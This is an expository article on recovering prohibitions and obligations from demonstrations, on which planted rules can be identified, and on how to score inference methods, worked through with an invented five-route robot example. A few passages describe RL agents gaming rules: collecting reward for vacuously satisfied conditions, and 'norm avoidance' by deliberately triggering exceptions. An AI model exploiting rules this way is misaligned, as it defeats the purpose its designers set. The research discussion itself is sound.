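# Rules that demonstrations cannot reveal, and how to score methods that recover rules from behaviour

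## The task of recovering rules from behaviour

Recovering rules from behaviour is a problem in machine learning and in the study of multi-agent systems. An observer watches an agent, assumes that it pursues some goal while following certain rules, and tries to infer the rules from its actions. The observed agent is the demonstrator ("expert" in most of the technical literature). A rule is either a prohibition, such as a ban on entering a room, or an obligation, such as a duty to clean up a spill within the hour. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually call such a rule a "constraint", and researchers on multi-agent systems call it a "norm".

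The observer sees only the demonstrator's behaviour, so no method can recover a rule that did not affect it. This makes it hard to measure how well a method works. Researchers commonly give an artificial demonstrator a list of rules and count how many the method finds, but some of those rules may never have made a difference to anything the demonstrator did. The literature has no agreed name for this problem and mostly discusses it in passing.

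People usually infer rules from behaviour because nobody has written them down, or nobody could. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of human drivers, who settle on an implicit speed limit and a minimum gap to other cars according to traffic, weather, the rules of the road and social custom. A self-driving car needs those limits to match human drivers, but no one can supply the figures. Even when rules are written down, they may not reach the agent that needs them. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, consider a software agent that joins an existing society of agents. The connection may be too slow to transmit all the norms, or the newcomer may lack the vocabulary in which the others express them. The newcomer could learn from seeing others punished, but where nearly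 everyone complies there is little punishment to see, so it has to learn from compliant behaviour instead.

### Constrained decision processes and the inverse problem

The standard model of goal-seeking behaviour is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to each next state, a reward $r(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

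A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a budget $\epsilon$. The agent now solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon ,$$

that is, it maximises expected reward while expected cost stays within the budget. If costs are never negative and the budget is zero, the agent may not incur any cost at all, and the constraint is hard. A positive budget makes it soft. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a soft constraint bounds only an average, so the agent may still enter a very costly state provided that it seldom does.

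In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) define a hard constraint as a set of state-action pairs and impose it by removing those pairs from the agent's options. Their example is a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on one road never exceeds 100 km/h, because of a speed limit, or 4 m/s², because its engine is too weak. Both limits count as constraints, and the trajectories don't show which one comes from the law, so an observer who wants to recover only the law needs other knowledge. Oren and Meneguzzi similarly acknowledge that some of the obligations their method proposes may be habits that agents follow because they have no alternative or because the habit benefits them.

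In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the observer knows the reward function and uses demonstrations to infer the constraint. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that a cost function solves the problem if and only if the demonstrator's policy is optimal in the constrained process that results from adding it. In practice, the observer sees a finite number of trajectories rather than the policy itself, and most methods work in a loop. They first train a policy to maximise the known reward with no constraint, then compare the states it visits with those the demonstrator visited. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes this comparison as training a classifier to tell the two sets of states apart; the classifier then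 serves as the constraint. The methods then train a new policy under that constraint, which makes it take a different path, and repeat the process until the policy reproduces the demonstrations.

Papers define the goal differently. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) aims to find a constraint set under which some optimal policy respects the same constraints as the demonstrator. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, aim to recover the unknown constraint function itself. This is a much more demanding goal because several different constraints can explain the same demonstrations. By convention, many methods select the smallest constraint that explains them.

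Recovering rules from behaviour depends on assumptions about the demonstrator, mainly that it obeys the rules and does nearly as well as anyone could within them. Scobee and Sastry state that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and that a single violation can lead the method to infer a laxer set of constraints.

### Why not learn a reward instead

An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, also starts from demonstrations but infers the reward function that the demonstrator maximises. Its results are also ambiguous. Scobee and Sastry give the extreme case of a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. They fix the reward and infer constraints partly because much behaviour can be described briefly as a simple aim plus some hard limits. For example, "do not hit pedestrians" is more natural as a limit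 than as a numerical penalty.

Whether a method learns a prohibition or a penalty matters when the result is used in a new setting. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives an example. The shortest path to a goal passes through a certain state and earns 10, the second shortest avoids that state and earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes the second. One observer concludes that the state is forbidden. Another concludes that it carries a penalty of more than 1, say 1.5, which lowers the shortest path's reward to 8.5. Both conclusions predict the demonstrations perfectly. If the second path's reward then drops to 8, the observer who learned the prohibition still takes that path, but the one who learned the penalty takes the shortest path, because 8.5 is more than 8.

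Yue and colleagues formalise this argument in theorems. They compare inferring a cost function with inferring a correction to the known reward, and find that the upper bound on the number of samples needed is lower for the correction by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.9. But the correction doesn't guarantee safety in a new environment, because changes in rewards or dynamics can cancel it, whereas a transferred cost function still rules out the critical actions that the two environments share. The argument assumes that what the demonstrator avoided really was forbidden. If the demonstrator avoided it only because its penalty slightly outweighed its benefit, the penalty should be transferred, and treating it as a prohibition would be a mistake.

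### Prohibitions and obligations

A cost that depends on the current state and action fits prohibitions well. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) simulate agents gathering apples beside a river. They write a prohibition as a set of actions and a condition that must not hold after any of them. For example, one prohibition bans moving to a cell that contains apples and lies in another agent's territory. They write an obligation as a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% dirty, an agent in the cleaner's role must clean it within 20 steps. The agent violates the obligation if the trigger occurs and the deadline passes with the goal unmet.

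The distinction between prohibitions and obligations is partly a matter of convenience. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that negation turns either into the other, and *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) gives both the same form, in which performing one action obliges the agent to perform a second within a set time, or prohibits it from doing so. They still differ in practice for an observer, who can detect a breach of the apple prohibition from a single step but, to judge the cleaning obligation, must remember that the trigger occurred and how long ago. A Markov model can therefore express the cleaning obligation only if its states include something like a running clock. Scobee and Sastry leave rules that depend on history to future work.

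Oren and Meneguzzi infer both obligations and prohibitions, each tied to a task, such as not passing through London when travelling anywhere. Their program first recognises which plan the observed agent is carrying out. It starts with a list of every possible obligation and removes those that a run fails to fulfil. For prohibitions, it generates other plans that would have reached the same goal. Anything that occurs in those plans but not in the observed one becomes a candidate prohibition and remains one until a run includes it. In an earlier, unpublished test on a simulated road network, a handful of runs left many spurious obligations on the list, as one would expect when the program starts by listing them all.

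### Planted rules and how to score a method

A researcher must know the right rules to tell whether a method has found them, and nobody knows the rules that real demonstrators follow. Liu and colleagues give this as their reason for not using recordings of human drivers as demonstrations in their benchmark. They instead add their own constraints to simulated environments, including robots that run and swim, such as a limit on how far the robot may go in one direction. They then train a demonstrator with a cost signal that is 1 whenever it breaks the added constraint and 0 otherwise. They keep the demonstrator's trajectories that contain no violation and give these to the method under test, without the constraint. Most testbeds follow this pattern. The rules that the designer adds are called planted rules, and they serve as the correct answers for scoring.

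A recovery score compares the inferred rules with the planted ones. Write $P$ for the set of planted rules, $L$ for the set that the method returns, and $|\cdot|$ for the number of members of a set. Precision is the share of the returned rules that are correct, and recall is the share of the planted rules that the method found:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap L|}{|L|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap L|}{|P|}.$$

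A method can buy recall by returning every rule it can think of, or precision by returning a single safe one, so researchers often combine the two. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. Intersection over union divides the rules common to both sets by the rules in at least one of them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,|P \cap L|}{|P| + |L|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap L|}{|P \cup L|}.$$

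The definitions give $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$. F1 and IoU therefore always rank results in the same order, and F1 is higher except at 0 and 1, where they are equal.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their apple-gathering agents five norms and had a learner choose among 68 candidates. After 300 steps, the learner's average recall was 0.83 and its average precision was 0.32. That is like finding about four of the five norms in a list of about thirteen, which would give an F1 of 0.44 and an intersection over union of 0.29. Precision is low partly because some candidates overlap logically. A river more than 40% dirty is also more than 30% dirty, and if a learner accepts both versions of a norm, one is counted as wrong. Scobee and Sastry use "false positive rate" in a nonstandard sense, to mean the share of returned constraints that are not true ones, which is 1 minus precision.

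The same formulas work for regions of space, with area in place of a count. Zhang and colleagues lay a grid of 161 by 161 positions over a maze and compare the truly unsafe region with the region that a method marks as unsafe. Averaged over four mazes, their method reached an intersection over union of 0.707, compared with 0.425 for the main earlier method. Because the methods learn costs on different scales, Zhang and colleagues count the 15% of grid positions with the highest learned cost as unsafe. A method therefore cannot score 1 on a maze whose unsafe region covers much more or much less than 15% of the grid.

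A behavioural score measures how an agent acts when it uses the recovered rules, without checking the rules themselves. The most common is the violation rate, which Liu and colleagues define as the probability that the agent breaks a planted constraint during a trajectory. Zhang and colleagues, in their mazes, define it as the fraction of time steps spent in violation. The violation rate should be reported with a measure of how often the agent reaches its goal. In one maze, an imitation method that learns no explicit constraint had a violation rate of only 0.001 but reached the goal from just 5 of 20 starting points. A violation rate of zero is not always attainable. In three of the four mazes, even a planner with the true constraint occasionally broke it because its controller cut corners.

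### A robot with five routes

A small invented example shows where recovery scores go wrong. A robot must reach a goal and can take five routes, each of which runs through one place.

| Place on the route | Cost of the route | Planted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 4 | Forbidden |
| Server room | 5 | Forbidden |
| Corridor | 6 | None |
| Loading dock | 8 | Forbidden |
| Roof | 12 | Forbidden |

The costs in the table represent time and energy, so the robot's reward is the negative of its route's cost. These costs are separate from the cost function $c$ of the constrained process, which here equals 1 on entering a forbidden place and 0 otherwise, with a budget of zero. The demonstrator knows all four prohibitions and always takes the corridor. The observer knows the goal, the routes and their costs, sees the trips through the corridor, and must infer which places are forbidden.

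The demonstrator takes the corridor, which has a weight of 6, although the routes across the lawn and through the server room reach the same goal with weights of 4 and 5. The prohibitions on the lawn and the server room explain this detour. The prohibitions on the loading dock and the roof do not, because those routes have weights of 8 and 12, and a robot that chooses the permitted route with the lowest weight would avoid them even if they were allowed.

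## When a rule changes behaviour and when it does not

A rule is binding if removing it while keeping all the others would change what the demonstrator does in the tasks shown, and non-binding otherwise. By this removal test, the robot's bans on the lawn and the server room are binding, and its bans on the loading dock and the roof are not.

The designer of a testbed knows the rules, so they can run the test by deleting one, letting the demonstrator plan again and comparing the results. An observer doesn't know which rules there are to delete.

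Researchers in optimisation have used similar tests for decades. Telgen (1978), in *Redundant and Non-binding Constraints in Linear Programming Problems*, calls a constraint redundant if removing it leaves the set of permitted solutions unchanged, whatever the goal. For example, a speed limit of 130 km/h is redundant on a road that already has a limit of 100. A non-binding constraint in his sense excludes only solutions the agent would not have chosen, so removing it leaves the best ones unchanged. Both kinds are non-binding under the removal test, since neither affects behaviour.

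Whether a rule is binding depends on the goal and on the other rules. If the cost of the corridor rose from 6 to 9, the ban on the loading dock would become binding. If the ban on the lawn were lifted, the ban on the server room would stop being binding, because the robot would then cross the lawn whether or not the server room was open.

Whether a rule changes behaviour can depend on how ties are handled. Suppose the route through the loading dock also cost 6. Lifting its ban would give the robot another equally good route, and its behaviour would change only if it preferred that one. Carlone, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Distributed Random Convex Programming via Constraints Consensus*, assume a fixed tie-breaking rule, so that each set of constraints has exactly one solution. Telgen calls a constraint non-binding only if removing it leaves the whole set of best solutions unchanged,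 so this ban would not qualify.

Non-binding rules are common. According to *Techniques for Removing Nonbinding Constraints and Extraneous Variables from Linear Programming Problems*, analysts tend to include constraints that don't bind because they fear leaving out necessary ones. People who write safety rules presumably do the same.

### Multipliers and slack

Many authors use "binding" in another sense, to mean that the solution lies exactly on the limit. The less ambiguous word for this is "active". Hazewinkel, in *Active constraint*, calls a constraint $g(x) \le 0$ active at a solution where $g(x) = 0$. Where $g(x) < 0$, the constraint is slack.

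The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions connect the two senses. Under mild assumptions, any solution $x^*$ of the problem "minimise $f(x)$ subject to $g_i(x) \le 0$ for every $i$" satisfies them. They give each constraint a number $\lambda_i$, called its multiplier:

$$\nabla f(x^*) + \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla g_i(x^*) = 0, \qquad g_i(x^*) \le 0, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_i\, g_i(x^*) = 0 .$$

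The equation on the left is stationarity. At the solution, the constraint gradients, each weighted by its multiplier, balance the gradient of the agent's objective. The inequalities require the solution to satisfy every constraint and the multipliers to be nonnegative. The equation on the right is complementary slackness. It requires the product of each multiplier and its constraint's slack to be zero, so a constraint with slack must have a multiplier of 0.

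Suppose an agent wants to choose a number $x$ as close to 3 as possible, so it minimises $(x-3)^2$ subject to $x \le 2$ and $x \le 5$. The best permitted choice is $x = 2$. The constraint $x \le 5$ is slack there, so its multiplier is 0. The stationarity condition is then $2(2-3) + \lambda = 0$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier on $x \le 2$, so $\lambda = 2$.

A multiplier is also the rate at which the agent would gain from loosening a limit. If the limit of 2 were raised to some $b$ between 2 and 3, the agent's best result would be $(b-3)^2$, which falls at a rate of 2 at $b = 2$. Loosening the limit of 5 would gain the agent nothing.

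An observer who knows that the agent wants to be near 3 and sees it stop at 2 can tell that something is keeping it from going higher. The observer learns only that the other limit isn't below 2, because the agent would choose 2 whether that limit were 2.1 or five million.

An active constraint may still be non-binding under the removal test. If the single limit $x \le 3$ replaces both limits, the agent chooses 3, which lies on the limit. But 3 was already its favourite number, so the multiplier is 0 and removing the limit changes nothing. Telgen objects to definitions of "binding" based on equality because they misclassify such cases.

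In a convex problem the opposite mismatch can't occur. A problem is convex if its objective is bowl-shaped (or flat) and any mixture of two permitted options is itself permitted. Carlone and colleagues prove that every constraint whose removal would improve the result is then active at the solution. Suppose instead that such a constraint were slack at the solution, so that removing it would make a better point available. By convexity, a small step from the solution straight towards that point would improve the result without breaking any of the other constraints. If the step were small enough, it wouldn't break the slack constraint either. The agent could then have done better with every constraint in place, which contradicts the assumption that it had found the best permitted point.

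This makes inference in convex problems fairly simple, since an observer needs to consider only the limits that the demonstrator touches. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, build a method on these conditions for demonstrators with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and linear constraints. A linear constraint on $n$ state variables has $n$ unknown coefficients if its right-hand side is known. They show that $n$ linearly independent observed states on the boundary determine the constraint completely, because each supplies one equation.

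However, the observer must know how many constraints there are and when the demonstrator was touching each one. If this is unknown, the method searches for constraints and multipliers that satisfy stationarity and complementary slackness as closely as possible.

Papadimitriou and Li acknowledge that inference can be inaccurate when the demonstrations don't interact with the constraints, and they choose starting states that ensure enough interaction. In their test with a simulated robot arm, the hidden constraints keep the arm's $x$ coordinate at 0.9 or above and its $y$ coordinate at 1.1 or below. The arm tries to follow a path that goes down to 0.8 in $x$ and up to 1.3 in $y$, so the task pushes it against both limits. The good results therefore apply to constraints that the experiment made binding. A third limit at $y \le 1.4$ would not have changed the arm's behaviour, so the demonstrations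 could not have revealed it.

### The detour as evidence

The robot's choice between routes is not convex, because no route lies halfway between the corridor and the lawn. Here a rule can be slack and still binding. Suppose the ban on the lawn requires the robot to keep off the grass, and the corridor is 20 metres from the edge of the grass. The ban then has 20 metres of slack, yet removing it would send the robot across the lawn. The argument about small steps fails because the better option is a different route, and any small change to the corridor route makes it worse. An observer who considered only the limits that the robot touches would miss this binding rule.

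A change of variables makes such problems convex again. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time the agent spends on each state-action pair. A constrained Markov decision process is generally non-convex in the policy but convex in the occupancy measure. The robot makes a single choice, so its occupancy measure is the probability of taking each route, and a ban on a place requires the probability of taking any route through it to be at most 0.

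In this form all four bans are active, because the robot takes each forbidden route with probability exactly 0, but the bans still differ in their multipliers. Given the costs of the five routes, the smallest multipliers that satisfy the conditions are 2 for the lawn, 1 for the server room, and 0 for both the loading dock and the roof. (Larger values also work, because a probability can't fall below 0 either, and the multiplier for that limit can offset an increase in the ban's multiplier.) Each of these smallest multipliers is the amount the robot would save per trip if that ban alone were lifted.

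A prohibition can be binding even if the prohibited place is unvisited. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a state unvisited if its occupancy is zero, so every prohibited place is unvisited when the demonstrator obeys. The robot visits neither the lawn nor the roof, but only the lawn prohibition is binding, because avoiding the lawn made each trip longer by 2 and avoiding the roof added nothing. An observer can recognise this detour as the trace of a binding prohibition only by knowing what the demonstrator would otherwise have preferred.

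### How a rule can fail to matter

In the simplest case, a rule does not change behaviour because the option it forbids is worse than what the demonstrator does anyway, as with the loading dock and the roof. Such a rule may start to change behaviour as soon as the relative attractiveness of the options changes.

The forbidden option may also be impossible. The car in Scobee and Sastry's example can't accelerate at more than 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. A legal limit of 6 m/s² would have no effect on it, even if its driver wanted to accelerate faster, so recordings of that car could never reveal the limit. The same law might well restrict a sports car.

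Obligations often go unnoticed because nothing triggers them. While the river in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation stays clean enough, the agent in the cleaner's role behaves as it would with no duty to clean. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) discusses a related difficulty with the rule that vehicles must stop if pedestrians are present at a crossing. In classical logic, an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so a car on an empty road satisfies the rule at every moment. An agent rewarded each time it satisfied the rule could collect rewards for doing nothing, and might learn to put off finishing its task. An observer also cannot detect the rule by watching cars drive over an empty crossing, because they comply every time but would behave the same way if the rule did not exist.

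Some obligations, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only after another rule has been broken. In AIhub's driving example, a driver must always keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind, and should slow down to leave more space in front if the vehicle behind gets closer than that. If only the demonstrator can cause a breach of the main rule, a demonstrator who obeys it never shows what they would do after a breach, so the contrary-to-duty rule is non-binding. The driving example is easier for an observer than most because another driver can close the gap from behind, so even a careful demonstrator may have to slow down. Liu and colleagues discard every trajectory that contains a violation, and a testbed that did the same after planting contrary-to-duty rules would accidentally discard exactly the trajectories that could reveal them.

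Sometimes the demonstrator has a reason to avoid the forbidden act that the observer doesn't know about. Suppose wet grass clogs the robot's wheels, so that crossing the lawn has a cost of 9, but the observer believes the cost is 4. The ban on the lawn is then non-binding, since the robot would take the corridor without it. But the observer sees what looks like a detour and infers the ban. The inference is correct, but the evidence doesn't support it, because the observer would have drawn the same conclusion if there had been no ban. In the loading dock case, by contrast, the observer knows that the route has a high cost and has no reason to infer anything.

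Behaviour alone may not be enough to distinguish a ban from a dislike. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, under certain conditions, a constrained process has the same solution as an unconstrained one with a modified reward, which subtracts each constrained cost times its multiplier from the original reward. For the robot, this means adding 2 to the cost of the lawn and 1 to the cost of the server room. Three routes, including the corridor, then tie for the lowest total cost, 6. Because such ties can occur, the exact equivalence needs a further term in the objective, such as a bonus for randomness, that leaves only one best policy. Without that term, the theorem guarantees only that the constrained solution is one of the best under the modified reward. Like the learned penalty in the survey by Liu and colleagues, the modified reward may also fail in a new setting.

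Finally, another rule may already block the same option. Suppose the robot has to fetch a parcel, either from a nearby storeroom with a single door or from a depot farther away. One rule bans the storeroom and another bans its door. If the designer removes only one ban, the other still keeps the robot out. Each rule is therefore non-binding, but removing both would send the robot to the storeroom. An observer who sees the robot go to the depot can infer that something keeps it out of the storeroom, but can't tell whether it is the ban on the storeroom, the ban on the door, or both.

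Telgen describes the same pattern in geometry, where several planes pass through the best point. Any one of them is dispensable, but not all of them at once. He solves this by removing constraints one at a time. If the ban on the door is tested first, it is non-binding and gets deleted, which makes the ban on the storeroom binding. This gives a sensible count of one dispensable rule instead of two, but which rule is labelled dispensable depends on the order of testing.

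*Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (Geng, Xie and Modarresi, 2019) studies optimisation problems in which each constraint comes from a random sample. It calls a problem degenerate if keeping only the constraints that pass the removal test changes the result. The storeroom is degenerate because neither ban passes the test, yet a robot with neither ban behaves differently from one with both.

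Geng and colleagues report that degeneracy is common in non-convex problems, such as scheduling power stations. The only general method they know of for finding the smallest set of constraints that produces the same result is to try every subset. For 20 rules that means solving more than a million planning problems, whereas the removal test needs 21, one with all the rules and one for each deletion. A designer who wants to know which planted rules affected the demonstrator can easily run the removal test, but in a degenerate problem its results for single rules can't be combined to judge the whole list.

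### Demonstrators who avoid a rule's conditions

An obligation that was never triggered may still be binding, because the demonstrator may have avoided triggering it. Suppose a driver can take either of two roads. The shorter one takes 4 minutes, plus 3 for stopping for pedestrians at a busy crossing. The longer one takes 6 minutes and has no crossing, so the driver takes it. Without the duty to stop, the driver would have taken the shorter road, so the duty passes the removal test even though no recording shows anyone fulfilling it. As with the lawn, the evidence of the rule is the detour, and an observer who looks only at moments when the duty applied will miss it.

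The term "norm avoidance" has a slightly different meaning in the literature. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses it for agents that formally comply with a norm while defeating its purpose, for instance by deliberately causing an exception. Under its formal definition, an agent is responsible if it caused the exception itself and then took advantage of it, unless it had to do so to reach another legitimate goal by compliant means. Even when something else caused the exception, the agent should take a compliant path to its goal if there is one.

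This kind of avoidance shows in an agent's behaviour only if the agent had another reason to bring about the exception. Applying the removal test to three of Alcaraz's examples illustrates this. One is a version of Pac-Man in which the player may not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so a player that maximises its score has a reason to seek out orange ones. Without the ban it would eat ghosts of any colour, so its preference for orange reveals both the ban and the exception.

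Another example is an agent that is allowed to buy electricity from the national grid only if it has drawn less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. It deliberately draws slightly too little, buys cheap electricity from the grid and stores it until prices rise. It would have no reason to draw too little without the restriction, so the shortfall is evidence of the rule.

The rule is much harder to infer from behaviour in the remaining example, where a tram must keep to a speed limit unless it is running late. The tram waits at a stop to pick up more passengers and then speeds to make up the time. A tram with no speed limit would probably do the same, because the extra passengers are worth waiting for in any case. The exception has made the limit non-binding, so an observer who assumes that the tram obeys its rules may conclude that no limit exists.

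Alcaraz expects agents that learn from demonstrations to be safe from norm avoidance, as long as the demonstrations contain none. It is difficult to check whether human demonstrations meet this condition. He gives the example of the rise in dog adoptions during the COVID-19 lockdowns, which commentators attributed partly to people wanting a permitted reason to go outside. Comparing a country's adoption figures with those of earlier years can reveal such an effect, but watching one person walk a dog can't, because someone who had always wanted a dog would behave the same way.

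## What demonstrations settle and what they leave undetermined

An observer who misjudges what the demonstrator wants can infer rules that don't exist and miss ones that do. Even if the observer knows the reward exactly and the demonstrator always does the best its rules permit, the demonstrations determine only some of the rules. The observer can work out which rules these are.

### Cheaper trajectories as evidence

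*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that the observer knows how the system moves, what its controls can do, and where each task starts and ends. The observer doesn't know a further constraint, the same in every task, that makes some region of the space unsafe. If the demonstrator is optimal, any trajectory that meets the known constraints and does better than the demonstration on the demonstrator's objective must break the unknown constraint. Otherwise the demonstrator would have preferred that trajectory.

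In the robot example, the argument proves that the lawn and the server room are banned, because each of those routes is better by the robot's objective than the corridor and runs through only one place. The argument doesn't apply to the loading dock or the roof.

A real robot has infinitely many possible trajectories, so the method samples the lower-cost ones using hit-and-run. This technique starts from one lower-cost trajectory, picks a random direction in the space of trajectories, moves a random distance that way without leaving the lower-cost set, and repeats. In the long run, it samples the whole set evenly. Sampling is fast when the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, because the set is then an ellipsoid, and slower when the set is irregular.

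The method then divides the space into cells $z_1, \dots, z_G$ and looks for a value $O(z)$ for each cell, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, that satisfies two kinds of condition:

$$\sum_{z \,\in\, \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0 \quad \text{for every demonstration}, \qquad \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{cheaper trajectory}} O(z) \ge 1 \quad \text{for every cheaper trajectory}.$$

The left-hand condition requires every cell that a demonstrator visited to be safe. The right-hand condition requires at least one unsafe cell on each trajectory that scores better on the task objective than the demonstrated one. Because the unknowns can only be 0 or 1, this is an integer program, which standard software can solve.

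A demonstration shows that every cell it visits is safe, but a lower-cost trajectory that the demonstrator did not take may reveal very little. If that trajectory crosses ten unknown cells, it rules out only one of the 1,024 combinations of safe and unsafe cells, the one in which all ten are safe. If it crosses a single unknown cell, that cell must be unsafe. The method therefore changes short pieces of a demonstration and keeps the rest, so that each new trajectory contains few unknown cells. It can sample the pieces separately if lowering the cost of a piece always lowers the cost of the whole trajectory, as it does when the total is the sum of the costs of each step.

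The program usually has many solutions. To find the cells that are unsafe in all of them, Chou and colleagues set each cell to safe in turn and check whether any solution remains. If none does, the cell is certainly unsafe, given the assumptions. This requires solving one small problem per cell, whereas listing every solution could take exponentially long.

They illustrate this on a 5 by 5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region and a demonstrator that takes the shortest safe path. At the start there are $2^{25}$ possible unsafe regions, about 34 million. Four demonstrations reduce these to 256 if the observer uses only the visited cells, and to 3 if the observer also uses the trajectories shorter than the demonstrated ones. Since 256 is $2^8$, the demonstrations must have left eight cells unvisited. The shorter trajectories show that six of these are unsafe. At least one of the remaining two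 is also unsafe, which leaves three possible regions. More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help, because no task on this grid has a shorter trajectory that passes through only one of the two cells.

The argument weakens if the demonstrator is only roughly optimal. If the robot's trips may cost up to 20% more than the best permitted route, only routes costing less than 6/1.2 = 5 must break a rule. The lawn route costs 4, so it must still break one, but the server room route costs exactly 5, so it may be permitted.

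### How far into a forbidden region the evidence reaches

Chou and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator moves at most a distance $\Delta x$ in one time step, an observer using their argument can prove a state unsafe only if it lies within $\Delta x$ of the edge of the unsafe region. To conclude that a particular state made the demonstrator avoid a trajectory it would otherwise have preferred, the observer must know that all the other states on that trajectory are safe. The states just before and after the unsafe one are then safe, so it is at most $\Delta x$ from a safe state.

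For example, take a forbidden square 10 metres on a side and a robot that moves at most half a metre per step. However many demonstrations there are, the provable part is at most a half-metre strip just inside the edge, which covers 19 of the 100 square metres. If the observer treats time as continuous, steps have no length, so the provable part shrinks to the edge, which has no area.

Even the strip is only an upper limit. If the demonstrator minimises path length, the observer learns nothing from a straight stretch of its path, because no shorter path connects the two ends. Similarly, in the experiments, the method couldn't prove cells unsafe along the long straight edges of the U because no shorter path entered the region there in only one state. The dynamics can also hide a constraint. If only one sequence of controls leads from the start to the goal, the observer has no alternative to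 compare with the demonstration.

These limits apply when any combination of cells might be unsafe. An observer who knows that the region is a rectangle can infer its interior from its edges. Chou and colleagues add a weaker assumption to their program, a preference for smooth regions, in which neighbouring cells tend to have the same status. With this preference, one version of the program recovered the U without error, although the provably unsafe cells covered much less than the whole U, so the rest came from the smoothness assumption.

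The choice of vocabulary can have the same effect. In another of their tests, a wheeled robot crosses hilly terrain and may only enter places where the slope is below 0.05. The observer knows that the constraint concerns slope, and divides slopes rather than places into cells. A single demonstration is then enough to recover the exact limit, which also applies to hills the robot never approached.

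The proofs also give conditions under which the method never marks a safe state as unsafe. In discrete time, the cells it proves unsafe all lie inside the true unsafe region if that region is at least $\Delta x$ thick. When the method converts continuous trajectories into cells, the same guarantee needs two conditions. Each cell must be wholly safe or wholly unsafe, and the method must check at least one point in every cell crossed by a trajectory that scores better than the demonstration on the task objective. Without the second condition, the method may miss the unsafe cell and mark a safe one instead. The estimate can then extend beyond the true region by as much as the system could travel during the sampled stretch. The experiments met only the first condition, and in one, with a simulated car, the method marked some safe cells as unsafe. Chou and colleagues report that further demonstrations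 tend to correct such errors.

They call their estimate conservative because it marks too few cells as unsafe rather than too many. Caution about labelling cells unsafe does not make an agent act cautiously. An agent that avoided only the provably unsafe strip of the 10-metre square could still walk through the middle if it found a way in, for example by taking longer steps than the demonstrator. Other researchers use "conservative" in the opposite sense, for an estimate that forbids too much.

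### A binding rule that nobody can identify

Suppose the robot has a sixth route, which costs 5.5 and runs through a kitchen and then an archive. The designer has forbidden the kitchen but not the archive, so the demonstrator still takes the corridor. The ban on the kitchen is binding, because without it the demonstrator would take the new route, which costs less than the corridor's 6.

The observer can see that the new route is more efficient and must break a rule. But banning the archive, the kitchen or both would have the same effect. The demonstrations therefore show only that at least one of the two is forbidden, just as they did for the last two cells of the grid.

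A rule set is consistent if the assumed demonstrator, following it, would behave as observed. Each of the seven places is either forbidden or permitted, so there are $2^7 = 128$ possible rule sets. A consistent one must forbid the lawn and the server room, permit the corridor, and forbid the kitchen, the archive or both. The loading dock and the roof can each be forbidden or permitted. That leaves $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ consistent rule sets.

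A rule is identifiable if all consistent rule sets agree on it, and undetermined if some contain it and others don't.

| Place | Planted rule | Consistent sets that forbid it | Status of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | Forbidden | 12 of 12 | Identifiable |
| Server room | Forbidden | 12 of 12 | Identifiable |
| Kitchen | Forbidden | 8 of 12 | Undetermined |
| Archive | None | 8 of 12 | Undetermined |
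| Corridor | None | 0 of 12 | Identifiable (as absent) |
| Loading dock | Forbidden | 6 of 12 | Undetermined |
| Roof | Forbidden | 6 of 12 | Undetermined |

The counts would be probabilities only if the observer thought all 128 rule sets equally likely beforehand, but few people would expect a building's rules to forbid half of it.

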